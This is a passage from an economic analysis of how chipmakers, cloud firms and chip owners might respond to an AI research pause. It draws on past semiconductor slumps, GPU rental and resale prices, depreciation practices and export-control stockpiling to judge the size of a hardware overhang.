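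The research firm New Street Research thought SpaceX had only brought small customers' prices close to those Anthropic and Google already paid, and that the market had not collapsed, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Musk said that rents were still rising for large groups of chips suitable for training but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). He has an interest in denying that demand is weak, but if he is right, training demand was the strongest part of the market, and a research halt would remove that part.

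Rents had fallen sharply before November and recovered. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, reports that the hourly rent for a B200 dropped from $6.11 to $4.22 in three weeks in June, partly because companies such as Uber had begun to limit their AI spending. By late October the rent was more than twice its January level. After November's fall, H200s and B200s still cost about twice as much to rent as in January.

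The November figures show that rents can respond within weeks when supply and demand change, but not how far rents would fall in a research halt. Supply and demand were changing at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from each. A halt would also free far more chips than Anthropic might return. If the world's working stock tripled in 2026, a halt at the end of the year would free about 13 million H100 equivalents, roughly 260 times as many.

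Lower rents had not yet led the largest buyers to cut their plans. SpaceX intended to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, more than three times what it expected to have at the end of 2026. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) describes data centre delays and the possible postponement of hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The delays came from problems with construction, electricity and permits, which hold back the use of new chips without reducing demand for them. Manufacturers therefore entered the winter unsure about future orders, but orders had not generally fallen.

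## How chipmakers have responded to falling orders

If a pause reduced orders for AI chips, the number of chips would depend on how manufacturers reacted. They could keep making chips and sell them at lower prices, leave machines idle, delay new factories or spend less on research. Chip sales have fallen sharply several times since the 1990s, and company accounts from those years show what manufacturers did and how quickly.

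### When a factory keeps running

A chip factory is very expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. Its fixed costs, mostly the price of its machines, are the same whether it makes chips or not. Its variable costs, such as raw silicon wafers, chemicals and electricity, rise with output. Stopping production saves only the variable costs, so the owner is better off running the factory whenever a finished wafer sells for more than the variable cost of making it, even if the factory loses money overall.

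Suppose a factory can make 10,000 wafers a month. Its fixed costs are $50 million a month and its variable costs are $4,000 a wafer, so at full output each wafer costs $9,000. If the factory sits idle, it loses $50 million a month.

| Situation | Wafers sold | Price | Monthly result | Better to run or idle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trade | 10,000 | $12,000 | $30 million profit | Run |
| Price falls by a third | 10,000 | $8,000 | $10 million loss | Run |
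| Price falls below variable cost | 10,000 | $3,500 | $55 million loss | Idle |
| Orders halve at the old price | 5,000 | $12,000 | $10 million loss | Run at half capacity |

At any price between $4,000 and $9,000, the owner loses money but would lose more by stopping. TSMC's accounts suggest that this range is wide in practice. In 2001, depreciation made up 55% of TSMC's cost of sales, according to its annual report to American regulators (*Form 20-F* for 2003). Depreciation is the yearly share of what a company has already paid for buildings and machines. TSMC's other production costs came to a third of its sales, so wafer prices would have had to fall by about two-thirds before stopping production saved money.

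The last row of the table matters most for a foundry, which makes only what its customers order. In the example, the owner would gain from cutting prices by anything less than a third if that filled the factory again. But a customer with a warehouse of unsold chips will not double its orders to get a discount. A foundry's output can therefore fall a long way while its prices stay far above variable cost.

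Contracts can keep chip production going for a while after demand falls. Chip designers often commit to buying a set amount or pay in advance to reserve capacity. In spring 2023, Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary* listed $7.27 billion of commitments for inventory and capacity and $3.40 billion of prepaid supply. A designer that has to pay anyway will usually take the chips if it can sell them. If it can't, it may pay a cancellation fee, which gives the foundry income even though its machines are idle.

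A manufacturer can also make chips without a buyer and store them, but stored chips lose value as better ones appear. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that memory makers reputedly held very little stock because prices fell so fast. If price-performance in the example keeps improving 1.26-fold a year and the manufacturer pays 10% interest, chips from a $12,000 wafer would bring about $4,500 in today's money after three years and $3,250 after four. The manufacturer could just cover its variable cost if it knew the pause would end within three years, but would not start stockpiling if it feared a longer one. The cost of packaging and memory would shorten the real limit further.

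### The slump of 2001

The industry's worst slump followed the dot-com boom. World chip sales fell 32%, from $204 billion in 2000 to about $139 billion in 2001. The industry's statistics body had earlier predicted a fall less than half as large (The Register, 2001).

TSMC used 105% of its factory capacity in the last quarter of 2000 (a factory can run slightly above its rated capacity). Two quarters later it used 44%, according to TSMC's *2001 4th Quarter Results* (2002). Over the same period the company's sales fell 51%, but its cost of goods fell only 25%, because depreciation continued.

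Wafer prices hardly moved at first. According to a survey of foundries by Burggraaf (2002), prices held even in the worst of the slump. TSMC's average price in dollars fell only 1% in 2002. The foundries had lost orders because their customers had too many chips, and cheaper wafers would not have changed that.

In an earlier, milder slump, output recovered nearly as fast as it had fallen. TSMC's utilisation fell from 102% at the start of 1998 to 58% two quarters later, and was back at 102% by the second quarter of 1999. The recovery after 2001 took longer, with utilisation averaging 73% in 2002 and 89% in 2003. Because so many machines had been idle, TSMC could sell 71% more wafers in 2003 than in 2001 while buying less and less new equipment.

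Spending on that equipment fell across the industry. The research firm Gartner put the industry's capital spending in 2001 at $44.4 billion, 29% less than the year before, according to Meg Villeneuve. Purchases of manufacturing equipment fell 37%. Vision Systems Design reported in *Worldwide semiconductor-equipment market dives 55.6%* (2001) that equipment makers shipped 55.6% less in the third quarter of 2001 than a year earlier. Taiwan, where the big foundries were, bought 65% less equipment over the whole year, according to Semiconductor Digest.

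TSMC kept cutting its equipment spending after its sales had recovered. It spent NT$70.2 billion (New Taiwan dollars) on equipment in 2001, NT$55.2 billion in 2002 and NT$37.9 billion in 2003, although sales grew by more than a quarter in both 2002 and 2003. One reason was that a rise in demand during 2002 had not lasted. Utilisation reached 79% in the third quarter of that year and then dropped to 61%, and in January 2003 the company announced that it would limit that year's capital spending to between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, its lowest level since 1999, according to EE Times (2003). Management wanted evidence that the new demand would last before it paid for more machines.

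As a result, TSMC's capacity stopped growing for about two years. Dividing its wafer sales by its utilisation rate gives a capacity of about 4.2 million wafers in 2001, 3.7 million in 2002 and 4.2 million in 2003. The chips on these wafers were more advanced than before, so the company's productive power still rose somewhat. But a fall in orders that lasted about a year delayed expansion for at least twice as long.

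TSMC continued its research throughout, raising spending on it by 14% in 2002 and 8% in 2003. It also kept building factories for the next generation of production, which used larger, 12-inch wafers. Its chairman, Morris Chang, said in 2001 that total spending would fall but work on these factories would continue (Chen and Tzou, 2001, *Capex to decrease in 2002, but TSMC will continue investments*).

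TSMC had a commercial reason to protect its work on new processes. Its newest processes, which could print features of 0.15 microns or less, brought in 1% of sales in the first quarter of 2001 and 21% in the fourth. For early 2002, it expected to use about 60% of its capacity overall but 90% on its most advanced lines. Customers who were still buying wanted the best chips, so a foundry that had stopped developing new processes would have missed the first orders of the recovery.

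### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Makers of memory chips face a different decision, because they sell standard products and can nearly always find a buyer at some price. Sales of computers and phones fell in 2022, and the chief executive of the memory maker Micron said the imbalance between supply and demand was the worst in 13 years, according to Fortune (2022).

Memory makers lost revenue mainly because prices fell. Micron's revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell 51% in the year to August 2023. Yet in September 2023 the company expected customers across the industry to take slightly more memory, measured in bits, in calendar 2023 than in 2022, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023).

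Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023) reports that total revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion that year, while the cost of goods stayed at about $17 billion, so the company sold its chips for less than they had cost to make. Excluding depreciation and the write-down of old stock, however, production cost roughly half of revenue, so by the simple rule Micron should have kept its factories full.

Micron cut production when orders fell. In late 2022 it began processing about 20% fewer wafers, according to an announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp, and by June 2023 the reduction was close to 30%. Even after writing off $1.8 billion, the company had $8.4 billion of unsold chips in August 2023, up from $6.7 billion a year earlier. Extra production would have added to that stock or pushed prices down further.

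Producing more chips lowers their price, which gives large manufacturers a reason to hold back that the simple rule ignores. Irwin and Klenow assume that memory buyers purchase about 1.8% more when the price falls by 1%. On that assumption, if a company with a quarter of the market expands alone, each extra chip adds only about 86% of its price to revenue, because the company has to accept a slightly lower price on everything it sells. Making the chip costs half its price, so the company would still keep running. If every manufacturer expands at the same time, an extra chip adds only 44% of its price to the industry's revenue, which is less than it costs to make. The industry therefore earns more when all its members cut output together. Micron's executives repeatedly credited cuts "across the industry" for the recovery in prices.

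Micron cut investment even faster than output. In September 2022, before cutting any production, it announced that it would spend nearly 50% less on wafer equipment, according to another release on TechPowerUp. Its total net capital spending fell 41% over the year. Research spending hardly changed, going from $3.12 billion to $3.11 billion, although the company was losing billions and had raised $6.7 billion in new debt.

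Micron moved idle machines from older production lines to its newest ones, where each wafer goes through more steps and so takes more machine time. The company expected to process far fewer wafers than in 2022 "for the foreseeable future", and warned that adding capacity again would take a long time. But the newest lines make more memory from each wafer, so output fell less in bits than in wafers.

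TSMC had a milder version of the same problem. Its 7-nanometre lines, which had been busy making processors for phones and computers, were underused in 2023, while it was starting up its newer 3-nanometre process. Its sales fell about 9% in dollars that year and its capital spending fell from about $36 billion to $30 billion, but it spent more on research than in 2022. It also dropped a plan to make 7-nanometre chips at a new site in Kaohsiung and decided to use the site for its next process.

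### Customers that Nvidia lost

A research halt would remove one group of chip customers while others kept buying. Nvidia has faced this kind of loss several times. When demand falls, it cuts or delays its orders from manufacturers.

In 2018 many people stopped buying graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, leaving shops and distributors with cards that nobody wanted at the old price. Nvidia (2019) reported that its revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 24% lower than a year earlier and 31% lower than in the previous quarter. Revenue from its gaming business, which sold most of the cards that miners had bought, fell 45% in a year, according to PCGamesInsider. Over the whole of the following year, Nvidia's revenue fell only 7%, with record sales to data centres.

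Cryptocurrency miners stopped buying chips again in 2022, when Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining. Ordinary demand for computers was falling at the same time. Nvidia (2023) reported that gaming revenue fell 27% in the year to January 2023, while data centre revenue rose 41%, so total revenue was flat. Nvidia's *Q4FY23 CFO Commentary* reports that the company took $2.17 billion in charges because it had too many chips, with $1.04 billion for stock it already held and $1.13 billion for supplies it had promised to buy. More than half of the charges therefore came from orders it had placed before it knew that demand would fall. Its research spending rose in both this slump and the previous one.

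The closest case to a pause came in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed this AI chip to comply with earlier export rules and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. It had expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, but found other uses for some of the materials. Its total revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier, because customers in other countries wanted all the newer chips it could supply.

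The H20 case supports the overhang argument in one respect, because a ban on selling to some customers did not make Nvidia order fewer chips in total. But unusually strong demand for Nvidia's other AI chips made this possible, and a worldwide research halt would affect customers for those chips too.

| Episode | Sales | Output and stock | Investment | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry, 2001 | Down 32% | Customers held excess stock | Down 29% | Down 10% |
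| TSMC, 2001 | Down 24% | Utilisation fell from 105% to 41% | Down 64% by the last quarter | Rose |
| Micron, year to August 2023 | Down 49% | Wafers started down almost 30%, stock up 26% | Down 41% | Flat |
| TSMC, 2023 | Down about 9% | Older lines underused | Down about 16% | Rose |
| Nvidia, quarter to January 2019 | Down 24% | Distributors held excess stock | Owns no factories | Rose |
| Nvidia, year to January 2023 | Flat, gaming down 27% | $2.17 billion in charges | Owns no factories | Rose |
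| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Up 69% in total | $4.5 billion in charges | Owns no factories | Rose |

### How fast output, capacity and research respond

Manufacturers can change output within two or three quarters. Adding new capacity takes years, but they can stop adding it much sooner. A major factory upgrade takes two years. According to Epoch AI, 12 to 18 months of that is spent waiting for equipment, and the rest is spent installing it and reaching a good yield (the share of chips that work). A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits.

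Despite these lead times, the 2001 downturn suggests that capacity would not keep growing for years after a pause began. Equipment shipments had halved within about a year of the peak, so many chipmakers must have cancelled or postponed deliveries. At the end of 2003, almost nine-tenths of TSMC's commitments to buy equipment and materials fell due within a year. Lead times limit how fast capacity can grow after a pause much more than they delay cuts when one begins.

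*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains why companies cut investment so quickly and restore it so slowly. A company that builds a factory cannot get its money back if demand disappoints. By waiting, it keeps the option to build later, when it knows more. Because that option has value and building now gives it up, an investment must promise more than a small expected profit to be worth making immediately.

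Suppose a chipmaker can build a factory for $20 billion during a pause. The factory will be worth $36 billion if the pause ends within a year and $8 billion if it continues, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The factory is therefore worth $22 billion on average, so building now has an expected gain of $2 billion. If the company waits a year, it can see whether the pause has ended and build only if it has. Missing a year of sales might reduce the factory's value to $33 billion, which would still leave a gain of $13 billion. The chance of that gain is 50%, so waiting is worth $6.5 billion on average, or $5.9 billion today at 10% interest, almost three times the expected gain from building now.

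This result comes from the gap between the good and bad outcomes. A company sure of the $22 billion would build at once. Uncertainty about how long a pause will last therefore reduces investment even if chipmakers expect a fairly good outcome on average.

The same reasoning makes owners slow to close a factory they already have, since they would have to pay again to reopen it. A company may keep a half-empty factory that it would not build today. After a pause, the idle machines could be back in use within a few quarters, as TSMC's were in 1999. This spare capacity is part of a hardware overhang, but a count of finished chips would miss it. It lets output return quickly to its old level, but not to the level it would have reached if growth had continued.

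Research spending responds least to falling orders. Figures from the market research firm IC Insights, published by EDACafe (2022), show that the chip industry's total research spending had fallen in only four years since the 1980s: by 10% in 2001, 1% in 2002, 10% in 2009 and 1% in 2019, when sales fell 12%. TSMC's research spending grew by an average of 25% a year from 1998 to 2012, with one small dip in 2009, according to Design & Reuse. New processes take years to develop and make their money in the next boom, so a company that expects a boom has little reason to interrupt that work.

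This record supports the earlier assumption that price-performance would double during a three-year pause, at least if chipmakers expected to find buyers for their next generation of chips.

### What lost production costs later

When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90% of the chips it produces may be faulty. Engineers use the results of each batch to adjust the process, and the failure rate can fall below 10%. If a pause reduces production, chipmakers will have fewer batches to learn from, and chips might cost more after the pause than they would have without it.

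Irwin and Klenow measured the effect for DRAM using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. Companies do not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. On average, the cost of a chip fell about 20% each time a company doubled its cumulative experience, with estimates for single generations between 10% and 27%. This means cost is proportional to *E*<sup>−0.32</sup>, where *E* is cumulative experience, because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> is about 0.8.

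Learning also affects whether a manufacturer runs or idles a production line, because each chip made today lowers the cost of every chip of the same kind that the company makes later. A manufacturer may therefore sensibly run a new line even when the chips sell for less than their current variable cost, if it expects to make many more of them. This reason for running weakens if a pause makes those later sales doubtful.

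The formula gives a rough upper limit on the effect of lost volume if we treat all AI chips as one product and count the existing stock of 100 as the experience so far. The table uses the first-year orders calculated earlier for two cases, no pause and a research halt.

| Orders in the first year | Experience at the end of the year | Cost per chip, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| 230 (no pause) | 330 | Same |
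| 141 | 241 | 11% higher |
| 46 | 146 | 30% higher |
| 0 | 100 | 47% higher |

The actual cost would be smaller. Manufacturers change to a new generation of AI chips every year or two, and Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips had only a weak effect on the next in two of seven generations, and no statistically significant effect in the other five. A company that makes few chips of one generation therefore starts the next with little disadvantage. Prices would also rise by a smaller percentage than manufacturing costs. Nvidia keeps more than half its revenue as gross profit, so even a 47% rise in its costs, passed on in full, would add less than a quarter to its prices.

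Companies also learn from one another. In the study, a manufacturer learned about a third as much from each additional chip another company made as from each additional chip of its own, whether or not the two companies were in the same country. If Chinese factories kept producing through an American pause, some of their experience could reach manufacturers elsewhere, though today's export controls and secrecy may hinder this more than anything did in the 1980s.

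The estimates may not carry over well to modern processors, which are far more complicated than the memory chips of 1992. The formula also assumes that a company never loses experience, which is nearly true after a short slump. Over a pause of several years, however, engineers who know a process well might retire or move to other work, and a factory would have to relearn some of it. Still, in a pause of two or three years, a manufacturer would lose much more from cancelled expansion than from lost experience.

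### How far past slumps predict a pause

If other uses of AI chips kept growing at their recent rate during a research halt, orders would still double in the first year, so past slumps would not apply directly. Factories would run at full capacity, and manufacturers would only put off some expansion because they had planned for faster growth.

If other uses only doubled, orders would fall by about a third in a year. World chip sales fell by close to that much in 2001, measured in dollars rather than computing power. If chipmakers responded as they did then, they would leave a large part of their AI production lines idle within two or three quarters, buy perhaps a third less equipment in the first year, and add little or no capacity for about two years. They would cut research spending by a tenth or less. If other uses stopped growing, orders would disappear, a far larger fall than any in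 these records.

Companies expected sales to recover from these slumps, but their expectations would be different in a pause. In August 2001 chip sales were 42% lower than a year earlier, yet the industry's American trade association predicted a rebound before the end of 2002 (eWeek, *Semiconductor Sales Down*, 2001). Its next forecast was that sales would reach $213 billion in 2004, passing the record set in 2000 (Martell, *Global chip sales to recover in 2002*, 2002). Micron told investors in September 2023 that it expected a record market in 2025. Manufacturers kept paying for research and held on to idle factories largely because they believed such forecasts.

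If governments promised to lift a pause only once AI was safe, no forecaster could say when orders would recover. Chipmakers would probably cut investment more deeply than in a normal slump and restore it more slowly. If the pause lasted many years, they might eventually require customer commitments before funding research into new processes, as they do before building factories.

A pause with a fixed end date would keep chipmakers' investment closer to normal than an open-ended pause would, making the hardware overhang larger. If chipmakers knew that training would resume in three years, they could order equipment at the end of the first year and have it working when customers returned. A government worried about a jump in capability would therefore have some reason to tie the end of a pause to conditions instead, even though chipmakers would prefer a date.

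In the slumps of 2001 and 2023, older production lines emptied while customers kept buying from the newest. But AI processors and the fast memory used with them are made on some of the most advanced and profitable lines, so a fall in AI orders would hit the part of the business that pays for research. The engineering professor Rakesh Kumar makes this argument in *AI helped save the chip industry* (Kumar, 2025). He writes that new manufacturing processes cost billions of dollars to develop, that few customers outside AI want to pay for more expensive chips, and that without AI the industry would need something else to sustain investment.

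Kumar feared that AI progress was stalling. The models of 2026 have shown that he was wrong, but his argument about research depends only on demand. That argument is probably too pessimistic for a research halt that leaves inference legal, because customers running existing models would still gain from faster and more efficient chips, and phone makers also buy from TSMC's newest lines. It is more convincing for a pause that also limits the number of chips, since Nvidia and TSMC would then develop better products that the law might not let them sell in large numbers.

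Besides working through their backlog, manufacturers could offset some of the initial drop in orders by shifting production to other customers. Micron shifted towards AI customers in 2023, when it planned to double its spending on assembly and testing, mainly for the fast memory that AI processors need, while cutting spending almost everywhere else. Making this memory took up so much factory space that the supply of ordinary memory fell. If AI companies ordered less fast memory, manufacturers could make more memory for phones and computers, but they would all do so at the same time and prices would fall.

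### What subsidies would change

Governments may influence how chipmakers respond to falling orders, because many regard chip factories as important to national security and pay companies to build them. In September 2023 Micron said that American grants were "essential to the viability" of its planned factories in Idaho and New York. It had received $710 million from governments that year, up from $115 million the year before, while its revenue halved.

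A construction grant reduces the amount a company risks by building early. For the $20 billion factory in the example, a grant of about $4 billion, offered only this year, would make building during the pause as attractive as waiting. If the company knew the same grant would still be available a year later, the grant would have to be about $7 billion to have the same effect. Subsidies with a deadline are therefore more likely than open-ended ones to keep companies building factories through a pause.

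Once a factory is built, a construction grant no longer affects whether it runs. To influence that, a government would have to pay the owner for each wafer or buy the chips itself. In the first example, a payment of $1,000 a wafer would lower the price at which the owner stops production from $4,000 to $3,000. But foundries usually stop because they lack orders, not because prices are too low, so government purchases would keep more machines busy than a subsidy per wafer.

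Tax credits for equipment do less to prevent a slump, and they make booms larger, because a company collects them only if it invests. TSMC's tax credits shrank in 2002, when it bought fewer machines, and the company expected them to grow again in 2004 along with its capital spending.

Subsidies could therefore defeat part of the purpose of a pause. Two governments that agreed to stop training larger models might each keep paying for chip factories, partly because they feared the other would be better prepared when the agreement ended. Chipmakers would then have little commercial reason to stop expanding, and manufacturing capacity could grow during the pause much as the overhang argument assumes. If governments wanted to keep the overhang small without closing any factories, they could start by suspending grants for new ones.

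## Whether unused chips would be stored, reused or scrapped

A fall in orders affects only new chips. Owners of chips already in data centres could rent them to other customers, sell them, store them until the pause ended, or scrap them. Only scrapping removes a chip from the overhang. But renting chips out, unlike storing them, earns money that can pay for more chips.

### When storage pays

Storing a chip beats selling it if

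*V* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> − *S* > *P*

where *P* is the price the chip would fetch today, *V* is its expected value when the pause ends, *T* is the length of the pause in years, *r* is the yearly interest rate and *S* is the cost of storage.

*V* is usually lower than *P*, because the chip gets older and better ones appear. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) tracks the rental price of Nvidia's A100 over six years. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour in 2020, and in 2026 the chip rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. This roughly matches the 21% annual fall that would follow from price-performance improving 1.26-fold a year, with no other factors.

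A second-hand H100 cost about $18,500 in March 2026, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of retired chips. If a pause lasts two years and the chip loses 18% of its value each year, it will be worth about $12,400 when the pause ends, or $10,300 in today's money at 10% annual interest. If storage costs $300, the owner ends up with about $10,000, which is $8,500 less than from selling the chip at once.

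A pause would probably lower today's price. If the price fell below $10,000 and the owner was sure it would return to its normal path in two years, storing the chip would be more profitable than selling it. But the owner could also rent the chip out and still have it at the end. The table compares the three choices using Zeoli's figures: a rent of $2.35 an hour, customers for 70% of the time and a running cost of $0.40 an hour. It assumes that rents fall another 18% in the second year and that the chip's price recovers fully at the end.

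| Choice | Normal market | Pause halves rents and prices | Pause cuts both by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $18,500 | $9,250 | $1,850 |
| Store for two years, then sell | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rent out for two years, then sell | $28,900 | $17,500 | $8,300 |

Renting out a chip is more profitable than storing it until rents have fallen by about 83%. The largest fall in a rental index in autumn 2026 was 24%. The threshold may be higher than 83%, because about $0.36 of the hourly running cost is for data centre space. An owner with a long lease owes that money anyway, so switching the chip off saves only about five cents an hour in electricity.

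If everyone expected the pause to end in two years, the prices in the last column would not last, because investors would buy chips at $1,850 to store them and push the price up towards $10,000. Prices could stay as low as $1,850 only if few people believed the chips would be wanted again. An owner who saw a 25% chance of a restart within two years, and thought the chip would otherwise be worthless, would value storing it at only about $2,300.

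Most owners would therefore keep their chips working if the law allowed it and they had customers. If a government required chips without a customer to stand idle, as the AI Futures Project suggests, the chips would stay in their racks, which is a very expensive way to store them.

Chips can lose much of their value during long storage. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for Nvidia V100s in May 2024, and by March 2026 the price had fallen to $50 to $60. Anyone who had stored one for those 22 months would have lost about three-quarters of its value. The V100 was already six years old when they bought it, and their price curves, fitted to a small number of eBay listings, suggest that chips lose value faster as they age.

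### How long chips keep working

Errors often interrupt AI chips' work, but the chips seldom fail permanently. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A40 and A100 chips produced more than 63,000 errors, yet a typical machine was available 99.5% of the time, because operators could usually recover by resetting a chip or rebooting a machine. Only six of the chips had memory errors that could not be corrected automatically, and most of those errors occurred during initial testing.

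Zeoli counts six chips that Delta's operators replaced, which gives rough yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, based on very few failures. He also explains that a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year is too high because it is based on interrupted jobs during Meta's training of Llama 3, and most memory errors need only a restart.

At a loss rate of 0.82% a year, the world would lose 2.4% of its chips during a three-year pause. If the true rate were 9%, the loss would be 25%, which is still far too small to remove a hardware overhang.

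Cloud companies have kept chips running for seven to nine years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes how operators at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five or six years and then give them lighter work for several more.

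Storing chips would not extend their useful lives indefinitely, because software support ends whether or not a chip has been used. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after the V100 launched.

Most of the world's chips are young enough to outlast a short pause. If the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year, only about 3% of it is more than three years old. If purchases stopped completely when a pause began, about 97% of the chips would be no more than six years old three years later. After five years, about 30% would be older than six, and after eight years all of them would be at least eight years old. Ageing would therefore do little to reduce the overhang from a pause of two or three years, but could remove much of it after seven or eight.

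Developers would still have some trouble using an old stock of chips for training, because one faulty chip can stop a job running on thousands. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5% to 20% more machines than they use, to replace those that fail.

### What company accounts add

A company's depreciation charges depend on how long it expects its servers to be worth keeping. According to theCUBE Research, the three largest cloud companies have all lengthened that estimate. Amazon raised its estimate from three years in 2017 to six by 2024, and Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs from four years to six in 2023.

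The companies then began to disagree about how long their equipment would last. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares their latest annual reports. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because of the pace of progress in AI, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. The same month, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Alphabet and CoreWeave generally use six years, and Microsoft uses between two and six.

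Amazon also retired some equipment early. The company said this cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 and was again because technology was changing faster, according to a statement quoted in the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. This is direct evidence that a large owner will sometimes give up working machines when better ones are available.

Some investors think even a five- or six-year depreciation period is too long. Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, answers that the companies' estimates are not unreasonable. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to depreciating chips by the same amount each year, since an H100 bought in 2023 would earn about half its six-year total in the first two years.

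Much of this dispute does not matter for a pause. One critic, in a Fortune article (2026), counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. That is a sensible test for someone deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner who already has one will keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. Even if Burry is right about profits, the chips would still be there when the pause ended.

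Short accounting lives could matter indirectly, through debt. Loans secured on AI chips usually run for three to five years, so a company whose rental income collapsed early in a pause might have to hand its chips to its lender.

### When old chips go to new owners

A limited power supply can make a working chip not worth running. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, and newer chips do more work with each unit of it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that an owner short of power may earn several times as much by replacing old chips as by keeping them on. For that owner, the true cost of running an old chip is the income a new one could earn with the same power, which may be far more than five cents an hour.

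A pause could therefore either lengthen or shorten the working lives of old chips. If buyers ordered few new chips, data centres would have spare power and could keep running old ones. If demand for inference kept growing and factories stayed busy, new chips would replace old ones about as quickly as before.

Owners can often move chips to easier work before retiring them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) cites this in arguing that fears about depreciation are overstated.

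Chips that leave the large data centres can also work elsewhere. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for about $32,000, roughly the price of one new H100 in 2024, and ran it for a year. It could serve a language model with 70 billion parameters. For each dollar spent on chips, it produced about three times as much text per second as a new system of eight B200s. But it used so much more electricity that such a cluster saves money only where power is cheap.

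Cheap second-hand chips would help researchers who run small experiments during a training cap. They would be less useful for a large run after the pause, because they would belong to many owners and come from several chip generations.

### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese companies have bought chips ahead of need because they expected a shortage. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then offered a slower version of the A100, the A800. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared further restrictions. About $1 billion of the chips were due in 2023 and the rest in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 too in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries could arrive.

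Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were also stockpiling fast memory from Samsung. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December, and Huawei used its stock to keep assembling AI processors after new supplies stopped.

These buyers expected *V* to be higher than *P* because, after the controls, they might be unable to buy the chips legally at any price. Most pauses would have the opposite effect, because factories could still make chips, better chips would keep arriving, and a developer who waited could buy more computing power for the same money. The Chinese purchases are therefore poor evidence that companies would store chips through a pause just because they had no use for them.

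They are better evidence about pauses that also limit chip production. If governments announced a quota a year before it took effect, customers would have good reason to buy early and keep old chips longer. The rush would be limited by how much factories could deliver in time, as the Chinese buyers found in 2023. Governments could reduce the rush by counting chips bought before the deadline against each buyer's later allowance.

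### Surplus fibre and surplus aerospace machines

Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than their customers needed. When the boom ended, most of the fibre carried no traffic and several owners went bankrupt. Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought a 61.5% stake in the company for $250 million.

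The fibre remained useful because it lasts for decades in the ground, and engineers could send more data through an old strand by replacing the equipment at its ends. New owners who had paid little for the networks could sell capacity cheaply, and internet companies later bought unused strands for their own traffic. The original investors lost most of their money, but the surplus fibre stayed available until demand caught up.

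Unlike fibre, a chip cannot be upgraded by replacing the equipment around it. Better software helps somewhat, but a chip made in 2026 will never have more memory or use much less power than it does now. Surplus chips would therefore lose value during a pause in a way that the fibre did not.

Aerospace machinery lost its value for a different reason. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) examines equipment sales from three Californian plants that closed in the 1990s, after American defence orders had fallen. The more expensive items from one plant, whose original cost was known, sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for the estimated value they had lost through age.

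The most specialised machines lost the most value. Forklifts sold at a 42% discount, machine tools at 63%, and profilers, which shape large pieces of fuselage and wing, at 84%. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than buyers outside the industry, but many aerospace companies were shrinking too. Little of the loss was due to technological progress, since these machines had hardly changed.

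Ramey and Shapiro also compare their results with 391 sales of used aircraft during a period when air travel was growing. After allowing for age, the aircraft sold for close to their replacement cost, because another airline could use them without changing anything.

If research halted but demand for inference kept growing, AI chips would resemble the aircraft, because one company's research chips can serve another company's customers. If demand for inference also stopped growing, every owner would have surplus chips at once, and few buyers outside AI need them. At 28 cents on the dollar, the $18,500 chip would sell for about $5,200. An owner confident of a restart in two years would then do better to store the chip than sell it, and better still to rent it out if any customer would pay more than the running cost.

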